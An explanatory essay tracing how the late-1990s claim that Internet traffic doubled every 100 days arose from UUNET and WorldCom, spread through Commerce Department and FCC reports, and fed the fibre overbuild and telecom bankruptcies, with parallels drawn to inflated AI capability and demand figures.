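# How inflated capability and demand claims spread and how independent measurement can check them

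## What the telecom boom was and how growth claims work

In the late 1990s, telephone companies, investors and officials in the United States made plans based on the belief that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days or, in looser versions, every three or four months. It was actually doubling about once a year. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the faster rate, and many of them went bankrupt when they did not get the customers they expected. In July 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, told senators that demand had turned out to double "merely every year" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2002).

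Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, pointed out that traditional voice networks were growing at about 10 percent a year and mobile services at 30 to 40 percent. *Internet growth* says that internet traffic, by doubling every year, was already growing faster than anything else in communications, and that this probably helped people accept the false figure. People could see that the growth was extraordinary, but few had a sense of how fast it was.

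Figures about AI can be inflated in the same way. The companies that sell AI systems hold most of the data on how well those systems work, how many people use them and what customers pay, and they use these numbers to raise money. This makes them *interested parties*, meaning that they gain if others believe the figures. *Independent measurement* comes from someone who controls the method and does not gain from the result. AI is also growing fast by any account, as the Internet was, so an inflated number does not look absurd. The consultant Vish Nandlall writes in *What will an AI crash look like?* (2026) that the AI building boom could end like the fibre bust, with huge losses for investors and cheap assets for utilities and infrastructure funds. That is an opinion. Measuring demand could settle whether the AI boom has overbuilt, which a comparison with the fibre boom cannot do.

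### The network, the companies and the crash

The Internet is made up of many connected networks. A household reaches it through an Internet service provider. *Telecommunications* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, likens the provider to an on-ramp. Most providers own only limited lines, so they hand data going further to a *backbone*, a high-capacity network that runs between cities and across oceans. Backbones are made of optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Digging the trench is most of the expense of a fibre route, so builders tend to put in far more strands than they need at first and leave the rest unused, or "dark".

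In 2000, an e-mail typically went from the sender's provider to one backbone, then to a second, and then to the recipient's provider. A federal agency, the National Science Foundation, administered this system until 30 April 1995, and there were good traffic statistics for its own backbone. Private companies then took over. By 2001, most of the backbone companies that GAO interviewed exchanged the bulk of their traffic at private connection points, and GAO found no public data for judging how competitive the market was.

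The largest of these companies was UUNET. John Sidgmore, who had run it, described it to the senators as the first commercial provider of Internet services. In August 1996 a local telephone competitor called MFS bought UUNET, and in December WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company from Mississippi, bought MFS for $12.5 billion in stock. WorldCom acquired more than 60 companies in all, including MCI, the second-largest American long-distance carrier, in 1998. When it tried to buy Sprint, the third-largest, the government sued to stop the merger. In *United States of America v. WorldCom, Inc. and Sprint Corporation*, the Department of Justice said that UUNET by then had 37 percent of the traffic of the fifteen largest American backbones, more than twice Sprint's share. UUNET's statements about Internet growth carried weight because nobody outside the company had a better view of the traffic.

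The boom began when the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competitors, just as the Web was bringing the general public online. Sidgmore estimated that in the four years after the Act, new local carriers invested about $55 billion and established ones over $100 billion. Global Crossing, launched in 1997 to build a worldwide fibre network, ended up with 101,000 route miles of fibre and more than $8 billion of debt. Several firms built nearly identical long-distance networks side by side. Powell cited estimates that capacity had grown five hundredfold.

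Telecom share prices began to fall in 2000. According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the crash came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded actual traffic. Price wars followed. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. On 25 June WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated its earnings. The fraud was first reported as $3.8 billion, and CBS News later put it at $9 billion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, and *The Great Telecom Implosion* (Starr, 2002) called it the largest bankruptcy in American history. Powell told the Senate Commerce Committee that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of market value in two years, and had close to $1 trillion of debt outstanding.

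A single growth figure does not fully explain the collapse. Global Crossing's chief executive blamed a slowing economy, falling prices and the slow arrival of fast connections to homes. His explanation had some merit, though he also had an interest in defending his company. The accounting fraud did not start the collapse either, because WorldCom's shares had fallen from more than $60 to around $1 before anyone outside the company knew of the fraud.

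### Traffic, capacity and doubling time

Much of the confusion came from treating traffic and capacity as the same thing. *Traffic* is the amount of data a network carries in a given period, such as a month. *Capacity* is the amount it could carry in that period if it were full. A company can double its capacity in an afternoon by switching on a second cable, but traffic grows only when people send more data.

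The British academic network JANET did this in May 1998, when it added a second 45-megabit-per-second line across the Atlantic. In its press release, JANET reported afternoon usage above 80 megabits per second, out of a new total of 90, and took this as evidence of suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily logs and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, although a reader of the press release would conclude that it had doubled at once. The busier direction of the link carried roughly 270 gigabytes on a typical weekday before the change and between about 290 and 340 afterwards. Because capacity had doubled, the average load fell from just under 60 percent of capacity to around a third.

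Both quantities have a *level*, which is how much there is at a given time, and a *growth rate*, which is how fast the level changes. A network can carry more traffic than another while growing more slowly. At the end of 2000, the slow-growing American long-distance voice network still carried about 53,000 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), while the Internet carried 20,000 to 35,000.

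A *doubling time* is one way of stating a growth rate: the time a quantity takes to double. To turn it into yearly growth, count how many doublings fit into a year. If the doubling time is T days, there are 365/T of them, and each multiplies the quantity by two, so over a year the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(365/T).

For a doubling time of T = 100 days, the exponent is 3.65, so the yearly growth factor is 2^3.65, or about 12.6. Doubling every three months gives four doublings a year, a factor of 16, and doubling every year gives a factor of 2. Percentage growth measures only the increase, so a factor of 2 is growth of 100 percent and a factor of 16 is growth of 1,500 percent.

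| Doubling time | Factor in one year | Growth in one year | Factor in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 1,500% | 16,777,216 |
| 100 days | 12.6 | about 1,160% | about 3.9 million |
| 4 months | 8 | 700% | 262,144 |
| 1 year | 2 | 100% | 64 |

The claims differ most in the last column. Over one year, doubling every three months produces eight times as much growth as doubling yearly, a gap a listener might put down to optimism. Over six years, the growth is almost 17 million-fold with three-month doubling and 64-fold with yearly doubling. Even small differences in the doubling time compound. Three months and 100 days sound like the same claim, and people used them interchangeably, but the nine-day difference leads to a more than fourfold difference after six years.

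Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic on American backbones grew from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000, an increase of roughly 1,200 to 2,100 times. Doubling every year would have multiplied traffic by only 64, while doubling every three months would have multiplied it by 17 million, thousands of times more than the actual growth. No row of the table fits all six years, because traffic really did grow at something like the famous rate in 1995 and 1996 but much more slowly in the other years.

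The formula can also convert annual growth into doubling time, which helps in interpreting loose statements. Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling each year" for any growth between 70 and 150 percent a year, because their evidence didn't support a more precise figure. Those rates correspond to doubling times between about 16 and nine months, so a doubling every 100 days is well outside the range.

### The parts of a growth claim

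In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that UUNET "estimates that Internet traffic doubles every 100 days". Odlyzko quoted this sentence in *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers. The claim includes a unit (traffic), a population (the whole Internet) and a source (UUNET). It omits the period over which the doubling held, and readers must infer the source's interest. An error in any of these five elements can undermine a claim even if the others are sound.

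The unit is the easiest part of a growth claim to get wrong, and reporting capacity as traffic is only one example. Investors in the 1990s cared about traffic mainly as a sign of future revenue, but it predicted revenue poorly, so even someone with a perfect forecast of Internet traffic could have lost money. American mobile phone calls at the end of 2000 produced only about 1,500 terabytes a month, a small fraction of what the Internet backbones carried. Yet the mobile companies took in about $49 billion that year, while Coffman and Odlyzko put Internet revenues under $25 billion.

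The population a growth figure covers matters because a company usually knows its own numbers but talks about the market's. If a firm with UUNET's 37 percent share grew 12.6-fold in a year while all its rivals doubled, the market would grow about sixfold, about half the firm's own rate, and the firm would finish the year with 79 percent of it. The firm could not keep outgrowing the market like this for long, because a company that has nearly all of a market can grow only about as fast as the market does. A true statement about one fast-growing seller can therefore become a false one about the industry when someone repeats it without the seller's name.

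A growth rate also applies only to the period it was measured over, and short bursts make bad forecasts. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60 percent a year between 1965 and 1970, to just over 150,000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if that rate had continued, the country would have had some 200 billion modems by the end of 2000. Similarly, the 100-day figure was roughly right for a time, but people kept quoting it as current for years afterwards.

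The remaining things to check are who measured the growth, how they measured it, and what interest they had in the result. Ten reports that repeat one estimate provide no more evidence than the estimate itself, and Odlyzko found no hard data behind UUNET's growth figure, though many serious people had cited it. UUNET sold backbone service, and faster growth made its business look more valuable. Its figure could still be right, since sellers are often right about their own products and are frequently the only people with the data, but someone else needs to check it before anyone relies on it. A source can also have an interest in a low number. A company facing an antitrust suit would rather its market share looked small, and an AI developer reporting on the dangers of its own models gains from a low estimate.

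Current figures about AI can fail at the same points. Capability figures mostly come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so they measure success on those tasks, which may not carry over to what a customer needs done. In productivity claims, the hours that workers believe they have saved are not the same as the extra work they finish. Adoption figures depend heavily on who is counted, since a person who tried a chatbot once and a person who uses it all day can both count as users. Revenue figures often multiply a single good month by twelve, although the full year has not happened yet. Forecasts of infrastructure demand, for chips, data centres and electricity, repeat the old confusion of capacity with traffic, because a company may announce a data centre without building it, or build one that customers don't keep busy. Telecom companies are among the builders this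 time. *Building the AI backbone, waiting on the AI billions* (Kendall, 2026) reports that the advisory firm Omdia regards the headline numbers for their AI infrastructure as ceilings and expects revenue to trail capacity for years.

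## Where the figure of a doubling every 100 days came from

The figure came from UUNET and was in circulation by 1997. It roughly matched how traffic had grown over the previous two years, but by then traffic was no longer growing at that rate.

### Traffic before and after 1995

Good public traffic statistics ended in 1995, when private carriers took over the backbone from the National Science Foundation and kept their numbers to themselves. Telephone companies had already done the same. While AT&T was a monopoly, it published its traffic to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. According to Hecht, in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*, competition turned such data into a trade secret, and no carrier knew the total any more. The San Diego traffic researcher claffy said in a 2001 talk, *Internet measurement*, that there had been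 "no real data since 1995" because providers would not release theirs, if they had any.

Some figures were still available from public exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other. But the network engineer Jeffrey Young recalled, in a mailing-list discussion that Odlyzko started in 2010, that by mid-1997 the largest carriers had almost entirely stopped using these points and were connecting to each other privately. After that, growth at the exchange points was a poor guide to overall growth.

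The table below gives the series from Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* and the yearly growth calculated from it. The numbers up to 1994 are measurements of the National Science Foundation's network, and those from 1996 on are estimates from limited evidence.

| December | US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Growth factor since the previous December |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
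| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 1995 | ? | ? |
| 1996 | 1,500 | about 92 over two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1.7–2.7 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 2 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 2 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2 |

Traffic doubled each year before 1995 and after 1996. During 1995 and 1996 it grew about 92-fold, which Odlyzko rounds to 100. That is six and a half doublings in two years, or one about every 110 days, so a claim of doubling every 100 days was close to the truth for the two years taken together. The figure for 1995 is missing, so nobody can tell how much of the growth came in each year. The growth may be somewhat overstated, because the 1994 figure covers one network and the 1996 figure is meant to cover all American backbones, including commercial ones that already carried some traffic in 1994.

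The cause of the spurt is fairly clear. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article by Dreazen, attributes it to Web browsers such as Netscape and to flat monthly prices, which turned a tool for scientists into a consumer service. The trade site ClickZ adds that America Online, a large provider, decided in those years to let its members onto the Web.

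Growth then slowed sharply in 1997, partly because the networks were full. Engineers later recalled that manufacturers did not yet have fast enough equipment and that local telephone companies were slow to supply lines, according to a 2010 summary by Odlyzko quoted in *RE: off-topic* (Lee, 2010). The carriers caught up with a burst of building in 1997 and 1998. Capacity therefore rose rapidly just as traffic growth was settling back to a yearly doubling, which Odlyzko thinks made the old figure easier to believe.

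### What UUNET's executives said

Dreazen traces the first formal mention of the figure to a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, a software company. In it, Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist, warned of a real and lasting "capacity crunch" and estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. Inktomi sold caching software, so a shortage of capacity was good for its sales too. *Inktomi Signs Network Caching Agreements*, a news report, explains that such software lets providers get more out of their existing lines. The earliest known document with the figure is therefore one interested party quoting another. The Commerce Department cited this white paper in 1998.

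Other accounts give different origins. ClickZ cites a 1997 press release in which WorldCom said Internet traffic was doubling almost every quarter. Hecht cites a WorldCom report from 1996, which is a little hard to reconcile with the dates, since WorldCom did not own UUNET until the last day of that year. A former head of network operations at MFS Datanet, another WorldCom acquisition, told Lee that faulty switches had held back traffic at the exchange points in late 1996, and that traffic jumped 70 percent in a single quarter after engineers replaced them. Lee suspects that the marketing department turned this into 100 percent in 100 days. The exaggeration would have been small, because 70 percent growth in 90 days is a doubling time of about 118 days. The accounts differ on the document and the year, but they all trace the figure to WorldCom or a company it bought.

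John Sidgmore, who ran UUNET and then WorldCom's Internet business, repeated versions of the claim for years but kept changing what was growing. In an early 1998 interview, which Coffman and Odlyzko criticize in detail in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, it was the bandwidth of UUNET's links, increasing tenfold a year. At ISPCON, a trade show for Internet providers, he announced an "Internet Law" under which "Internet technology expands" every three to four months, according to *John Sidgmore Says Internet Will Consume Entire Telco Industry*. Nobody can measure the expansion of technology. In Chan's newspaper profile, *Uunet's John Sidgmore preaches his technological gospel to Yvonne Chan*, the claim was that the Net itself "doubles in size every 3.5 months". Chan also told readers that UUNET stood to gain enormously from such growth.

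Sidgmore also said in the 1998 interview that WorldCom's Internet revenue was about doubling each year, which was a warning sign. If a company sells five times as much bandwidth per dollar as it did a year earlier, its prices must have fallen by four-fifths, but Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that UUNET's prices had not fallen recently. Both of Sidgmore's statements could be true only if something unusual was happening inside the network, such as UUNET building far more capacity than it sold.

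### Capacity and traffic

O'Dell was more careful about units, at least by 2000. In *The future of the Internet*, a talk at Stanford that May, O'Dell (2000) explained that UUNET measured its network in OC-12 route miles. An OC-12 is a circuit that carries 622 megabits per second, and one mile of it counts as one unit, so the measure rises when UUNET makes a line faster or longer. O'Dell said that this quantity, which measures capacity and covers only UUNET, doubled "every four months or so".

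O'Dell's slides at the talk included maps of UUNET's American backbone, which give 5,281 OC-12 miles in mid-1997, 38,485 in mid-1998 and 268,794 in mid-1999. Those are yearly factors of 7.3 and 7.0, or a doubling about every 130 days, which fits "every four months or so". A doubling every 100 days would be a factor of 12.6 a year, so the famous figure was too high even for UUNET's own capacity in the years the maps cover. The labels on the maps also mix up capacity and traffic. The Atlantic links are labelled "capacity" and the links to Canada "traffic", but the Canadian values are suspiciously round, at 50 megabits, 400 megabits and 3.5 gigabits per second, and are probably capacity as well.

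O'Dell also told the Stanford audience that UUNET had scaled its network a million-fold between 1993 and 1999, or tenfold every year. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, noticed that the slides showed only sevenfold growth, and worked backwards from the 1997 map at the tenfold rate. At that rate, UUNET would have had about five OC-12 miles in mid-1994, equal to some 2,000 miles of the 1.5-megabit lines then common, which is too little for even one such line from coast to coast.

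O'Dell made the clearest statement six months later. On 28 November 2000 the technologist Dave Farber sent Odlyzko's article on the myth of Internet growth to a widely read mailing list. O'Dell replied within hours, and Soo forwarded his message to network engineers in *RE: pretty cool paper* (2000). O'Dell wrote that the traffic customers sent into UUNET's network was doubling every year, and that the network's capacity had to double about every four months, or grow eightfold a year, to carry it. He said that people who thought the two rates contradicted each other were confusing different things.

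O'Dell's explanation was based on the shape of the network. When one cable joins two cities, capacity and traffic grow together. In a real network, users expect every computer to reach every other about equally well, and the popular destinations change from moment to moment, so the carrier has to keep spare capacity on many long routes for surges it cannot predict.

Spare room of this kind is a real need, but it cannot sustain the growth rates O'Dell gave. If capacity is measured in speed times distance, then

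capacity = traffic × average distance ÷ utilisation,

where utilisation is the fraction of the capacity in use. For capacity to grow eightfold while traffic doubles, distance divided by utilisation has to quadruple every year. Distances within a continent have a limit. If they stay the same, a network that starts half full is one-eighth full after a year and about 3 percent full after two. A company might do this briefly while extending its network into new cities, or by overbuilding, but customers do not need it year after year.

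On the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, capacity outgrew traffic by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, compared with the factor of 4 that O'Dell's figures imply. Odlyzko found from SWITCH's own data that between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on the link grew 88 percent a year and capacity grew 165 percent.

Even specialists confused the growth of traffic with the growth of capacity. At a conference in May 1998, Bob Lucky, whom Odlyzko describes as an industry insider, asked Sidgmore how fast traffic was growing. Sidgmore apparently thought the question was about capacity and gave the growth rate for that instead, and neither of them noticed the mismatch.

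### One company and a short period

UUNET's growth also did not represent that of the whole Internet. Jessica Yu, an engineer who worked at the backbone company ANSnet and later at UUNET, told Odlyzko that she had heard O'Dell present the 100-day figure and understood it to describe only UUNET's traffic. She argued that O'Dell had no basis for a claim about other networks, because each carrier could collect statistics only on its own backbone. By Odlyzko's account, Sidgmore made it fairly plain in his 1998 conference talk that UUNET was growing faster than its competitors and gaining market share.

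The 100-day figure is doubtful even for UUNET's own traffic after 1996. Another contributor to the discussion, who gave only the name Min, remembered statistics showing that the traffic UUNET exchanged privately with other networks grew 3.5 times, apparently per year, for roughly two years. That would be a doubling about every 200 days. This is one person's memory of one part of the traffic, but it is closer to a measurement than anything UUNET published.

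Small networks could grow that fast. One engineer's company went from 1 megabit per second to over 1,000 between about 1998 and 2000, a faster rate than UUNET ever claimed. Dorian Kim, who had worked at large carriers, usually saw traffic double every 9 to 14 months, but he would not have been surprised by a tenfold rise over a period of 6 to 12 months between 1996 and 1998, as backbones moved to faster lines. Young thought the 100-day figure might have been a spike after a backlog of customers was connected all at once. Someone could therefore have seen the rate and reported it honestly, but none of these explanations gives a reason to expect it to last.

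UUNET nonetheless went on presenting it as lasting. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the *Washington Post* that "over the past five years, Internet usage has doubled every three months", as Dreazen reports. That would be twenty doublings, or growth by a factor of just over a million. Odlyzko's estimates allow a factor of about 2,000 at most, over six years. The claim also fails if "usage" means capacity. Odlyzko calculated that if the American backbone's capacity had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have needed over 600,000 coast-to-coast links of 2.5 gigabits per second by the end of 2000, far more than all the fibre in the ground could carry.

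### Whether UUNET meant to mislead

By 2002 WorldCom officials had conceded to Dreazen that Internet traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days. They denied deliberately giving out misleading data and said the number had referred to the total capacity of the company's backbone, which was growing fast to keep up with orders. Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's early designers and by then a senior vice president at WorldCom, called it "an honest characterization of what kind of demand we were seeing". But orders are not the same as traffic or capacity. Internet providers that expect traffic to surge will order lines in advance, so a growth figure based on their orders partly measures how many providers expect a surge.

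Anonymous sources familiar with the situation told Dreazen that UUNET routinely counted fibre capacity as traffic, which could have been carelessness as easily as deceit. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, called O'Dell and Sidgmore's talks "transparent nonsense" and accused WorldCom of telling some people that its heavy spending was over and others that it would grow tenfold a year. Two years later, Odlyzko granted that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001 both men had been speaking of UUNET's capacity, and called it a mystery that the press and public had heard something else. Yu thought it unfair to assume that anyone had misled the public on purpose, because the statistics might have reflected a short-lived anomaly.

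Engineers had discussed this well before the crash. Donelan (2000) recalled on their mailing list that members had traced the number to a comment by O'Dell a couple of years earlier and had concluded that it was, at best, "taken very much out of context". When Odlyzko asked the list again in 2010, Randy Bush and others remembered O'Dell saying nine months, and Bush reported that O'Dell remembered it that way too. Doubling every nine months would mean growth of about 150 percent a year, at the top of the range Odlyzko considers possible for traffic. Odlyzko asked for any document containing that number and said he had never seen such a claim from anyone at WorldCom or UUNET. Documents from the time should count for more than memories from a decade later, particularly memories that make the speaker look right.

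The capacity defence fits O'Dell's talk and message of 2000 well, but it fits the 1997 white paper poorly because the paper said "traffic". Inktomi may have garbled what O'Dell said, or O'Dell may have been describing the real traffic spurt that had just ended. In either case the claim would have started innocently, and nothing in the surviving documents proves that O'Dell or Sidgmore deliberately lied. UUNET as a company is harder to excuse, because it was the source of the number and had the statistics to correct it. Boyne was still giving the *Washington Post* the three-month version about ten weeks before UUNET's chief scientist wrote that traffic was doubling once a year.

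## How the figure spread and what it did to investment and policy

UUNET's estimate became famous through the United States government. On 15 April 1998 the Department of Commerce published *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues on how the Internet was changing American business. The report gives the figure twice. On page 8 it credits UUNET, but on page 2, in a list of examples of the past year's growth, it states only that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days" and gives the source in an endnote.

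Newspapers picked up the version that left out UUNET. The news agency AP opened its story with the doubling and attributed it to "the government". Within a day or so, a seller's estimate was being reported as an official statistic, although the department had measured nothing itself. A month later, *Every 100 Days* (Curt, 1998), a newspaper column about the Internet, remarked that quotations from the report had "ricocheted through mass media" and that the one about doubling had stuck.

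### One source behind many citations

The Commerce Department's report cites a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, the caching company, as its source for the number, both in note 6 to the sentence on page 2 and in note 27 to the sentence on page 8. *Words Matter*, on the security blog TaoSecurity, mistakenly gives the source as a December 1997 telephone interview with John Osborn of J.D. Power and Associates, a market research firm. The mistake is easy to make because the note numbering restarts in each appendix. The Osborn interview is note 6 to Appendix 5, on retail sales, where it appears next to notes about car dealers on the Web.

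In note 6, Margherio and colleagues added that Inktomi's data came from UUNET and that traffic meant the bits going across the network. They therefore took the figure to be about traffic, though UUNET may have meant something else. The earliest traceable source is O'Dell, whom the paper quoted. Odlyzko (2010) noted in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* that the paper had disappeared from the Web, so ordinary readers could no longer trace the figure back to him.

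The Commerce report warned that reliable economy-wide statistics were hard to find and that it would rely on examples from companies and industries. Its own numbers also gave some reason to doubt the traffic figure. It put the world's Internet users at 28 to 40 million in 1996 and 101 million at the end of 1997, a 2.5- to 3.6-fold increase. If traffic had grown 12.6-fold in the same year, the average user would have had to generate 3.5 to 5 times as much traffic, when the usual home connection was still a 28.8-kilobit modem.

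The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repeated the figure next. On 8 February 2000, its staff published a survey of the industry, *Telecommunications @ the Millennium* (2000), which described the growth of the Internet and of online commerce as "one of the drivers causing data traffic to double every 100 days". The survey gives sources for its charts but not for this claim. The FCC's chairman, William Kennard, released the survey that day in a speech at the National Press Club, where he said that "Internet traffic is doubling every 100 days" (Kennard (2000), in *FCC Chairman Comments on Telecommunications Progress*). At that rate, traffic would have grown a hundredfold in the 22 months since the Commerce report, compared with about three and a half times if it had doubled every year.

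Dreazen looked into the Commerce and FCC reports that repeated the statistic and found that WorldCom was their only source for it. A reader who saw the figure in all of these places would reasonably have thought it well established.

The figure also changed as people repeated it. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote in a book published in 2000 that "in 1999, data traffic was doubling every 90 days". That is growth of almost 17-fold a year, faster than UUNET's figure, and Hundt applied it to a year in which traffic only doubled. In his slides *Internet traffic growth*, Odlyzko puts Hundt's sentence beside one from *Business Week*, which reported in October 2000 that traffic was doubling every three months.

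Companies with fibre to sell cited the figure to investors. When James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, discussed the company's third quarter with financial analysts in late 2000, he cited a doubling of traffic every three or four months, according to Odlyzko, as proof that the US fibre supply could not possibly meet demand over the next few years. AT&T's Internet service, WorldNet, was meanwhile telling its customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, or doubled about every 110 days.

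In an April 1998 research note recommending Level 3, Jack Grubman, a star analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is. Dreazen quotes this as an example of how analysts thought. The passage contains no growth rate, so it is poor evidence that Grubman relied on UUNET's figure. But it makes an even stronger claim, and one that is harder to disprove than a doubling time, because "it will get used" has no date attached.

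Some reports of rapid growth came from sources other than UUNET. Keith Mitchell, who chaired the London exchange point LINX, said that LINX's traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". An exchange can measure its own traffic, so this was real evidence, but it covered only one exchange. Another engineer later recalled LINX's traffic growing 5.5-fold in a year, or doubling about every 148 days. People who heard such local figures may well have thought they confirmed the global one.

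The Commerce Department never added a correction to its online text. The sentence was still there when a web archive captured the page *emerging digital economy* in October 2012.

### Why people who knew better kept quiet

Many engineers had stopped believing the figure by the late 1990s. Odlyzko uses the term *information viscosity* for the slow spread of relevant facts that are available but that people seldom pass on. In August 2010 he looked for more evidence of it. In *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years*, Odlyzko (2010) asked people who had worked in telecom at the time how fast they and their colleagues had believed traffic was growing, and what they had thought of UUNET's claim. He also sent the questions to the network engineers' mailing list, and reported the answers in *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*.

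The answers depended largely on when people had entered the business and where they had worked. Those who arrived in the late 1990s, particularly at small providers, tended to take the claim seriously. One had seen a company's traffic grow a thousandfold in two years, or about thirtyfold a year. Such people often assumed their own experience was typical, and few gave the claim much thought because they were too busy keeping their networks running.

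People who had started earlier and worked at large networks were fairly sure that neither UUNET's traffic nor its capacity could be growing at the advertised rate. They could not see inside UUNET, but they could watch the traffic it exchanged with them. Their salespeople knew which customers were changing carriers, and equipment makers told them about deliveries. Growth on their own networks had settled at a doubling each year or slightly more.

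These memories date from a decade later, and engineers had an obvious reason to remember themselves as sceptics. Odlyzko says that the veterans did not discuss the matter publicly even among network engineers, but some of them had questioned the number on their own mailing list by 2000. They seem not to have told outsiders.

Senior managers at Genuity, a large backbone company, decided not to publish its real growth because they feared people would suspect it of losing market share. The fear was reasonable. If a carrier's traffic doubled in a year when investors wrongly believed the market had grown 12.6-fold, its share would appear to have fallen to about 16 percent of its previous level (2 ÷ 12.6), a loss of 84 percent. A single company could not correct this impression, because it could prove its own growth but not the market's.

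At the end of 2000, AT&T's WorldNet was telling customers that growth was tenfold a year. Some of them noticed that Coffman and Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T's own laboratory, put it at only twofold, and they asked WorldNet to explain. Its managers called Odlyzko in. The managers had never heard of the research, although he and Coffman had publicised it within the company. Odlyzko persuaded them with the published papers and further data from AT&T's network, and they agreed to stop giving customers the tenfold figure.

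The slower growth rate was good news for AT&T, whose own Internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year. If the market had been growing tenfold, AT&T's share would have been falling by more than half every year. Because the market was only doubling, its share was doubling too. Yet many of those present, including engineers, seemed disappointed. Odlyzko's explanation is partly that they had believed in explosive growth. They also could no longer ask head office for more money on the grounds that they were falling behind.

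Other companies found the figure useful in the same way. One respondent told Odlyzko that it helped in internal fights over power and resources, and he infers that others used it similarly. Explosive Internet growth seemed to justify plans to expand without close scrutiny. Another respondent said that engineers at one large backbone company had routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts before the growth spurt of 1995 and 1996. At the height of the boom, the respondent said, the marketers were telling the engineers to plan for twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary. Odlyzko was still trying to confirm this account.

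Odlyzko had seen the pattern before with network utilisation. Good engineers knew that data networks ran mostly empty, and usually knew why, but almost all senior managers were convinced that congestion was normal. An engineer who wanted an upgrade would report 80 percent utilisation and heavy data loss without mentioning that the figures came from the busiest hour on one important link. The upgrade might still be justified, but explaining why to a finance chief was harder than reporting the number without context. Odlyzko thought that few people lied, but that many had reasons to leave their superiors with a false impression.

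Loyalty also mattered. Several veterans said they belonged to a small, select group and did not think it right to disparage one of their own in front of outsiders or newcomers.

Odlyzko argues that all this undermines the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that market prices reflect the available information. The dates give his argument some support, since he and Coffman published their first estimate in October 1998 and telecom shares did not begin to fall until 2000. But investors had to weigh that estimate against a government report and the largest carrier's statements, while the traffic data that might have settled the matter stayed private.

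### The fibre glut

According to Dreazen, the belief in rapid growth led more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks. FCC staff tallied the construction in February 2000 and took it as a sign of health. The long-distance carriers' fibre routes had nearly doubled in length since 1995, and new local carriers had laid another 162,000 route miles. The staff expected undersea cable capacity to grow about 140-fold from 1996 to 2001, whereas traffic that doubled every year would grow only 32-fold over the same period.

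By 2002, carriers were using only 2.7 percent of the fibre installed in the United States, according to an estimate that Dreazen takes from the research firm TeleGeography. Most of the cost was in the digging, so this does not mean that 97 percent of the money was wasted. How long the spare strands stay idle depends on how fast use grows. If each strand carries a fixed amount, use has to double a little over five times to go from 2.7 percent to full. That takes about 17 months if use doubles every 100 days, and more than five years if it doubles every year. A lender who believed the faster rate would have expected the empty fibre to be needed soon, but many of the borrowers could not pay interest for five years while they waited for demand.

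Prices fell because so many sellers had spare capacity. Dreazen reports an average drop of 65 percent in each of the two years before the article, which left prices at about 12 percent of where they had started. If a carrier's sales grew in line with traffic, its revenue changed each year by the growth factor times the price factor. With traffic doubling, that is 2 × 0.35, or 0.7, so the carrier would have earned 30 percent less each year while moving twice as much data. With 12.6-fold growth, its revenue would have more than quadrupled. This is only a rough guide, because real carriers also sold lines at fixed rates, but it shows how a company could go broke while traffic was doubling every year.

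Most of the long-haul data carriers filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure that protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises. Dreazen lists 360networks, XO, E.spire, Velocita and McLeod, along with Global Crossing and WorldCom, among the companies that filed for protection or decided to liquidate. Level 3 survived, though its shares had lost more than 95 percent of their value. A $500 million investment from a group led by Warren Buffett let it start buying weaker rivals. Dreazen expected more failures, because carriers that came out of bankruptcy without their old debts could charge less than those still paying interest.

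In an *Economist* survey quoted by TaoSecurity, Odlyzko estimated that $150 billion was spent on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. These sums are rough because deciding which networks were unnecessary takes judgement. They are also far smaller than the $2 trillion of lost market value that Powell described to the Senate, most of which had never been spent on anything.

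### What policymakers did with the figure

Officials used the figure mainly to support policies they already favoured. Margherio and colleagues ended their report by advising governments to regulate and tax electronic commerce lightly and to let private capital build most of the networks. They gave as reasons the pace of technical change and the fact that the Internet crosses national borders. The traffic figure was one of several signs of that pace, along with the numbers of users and registered domain names, and the advice would read much the same without it. When AP reported on the document, Congress already had before it a bill, supported by President Clinton, for a three-year moratorium on new Internet taxes.

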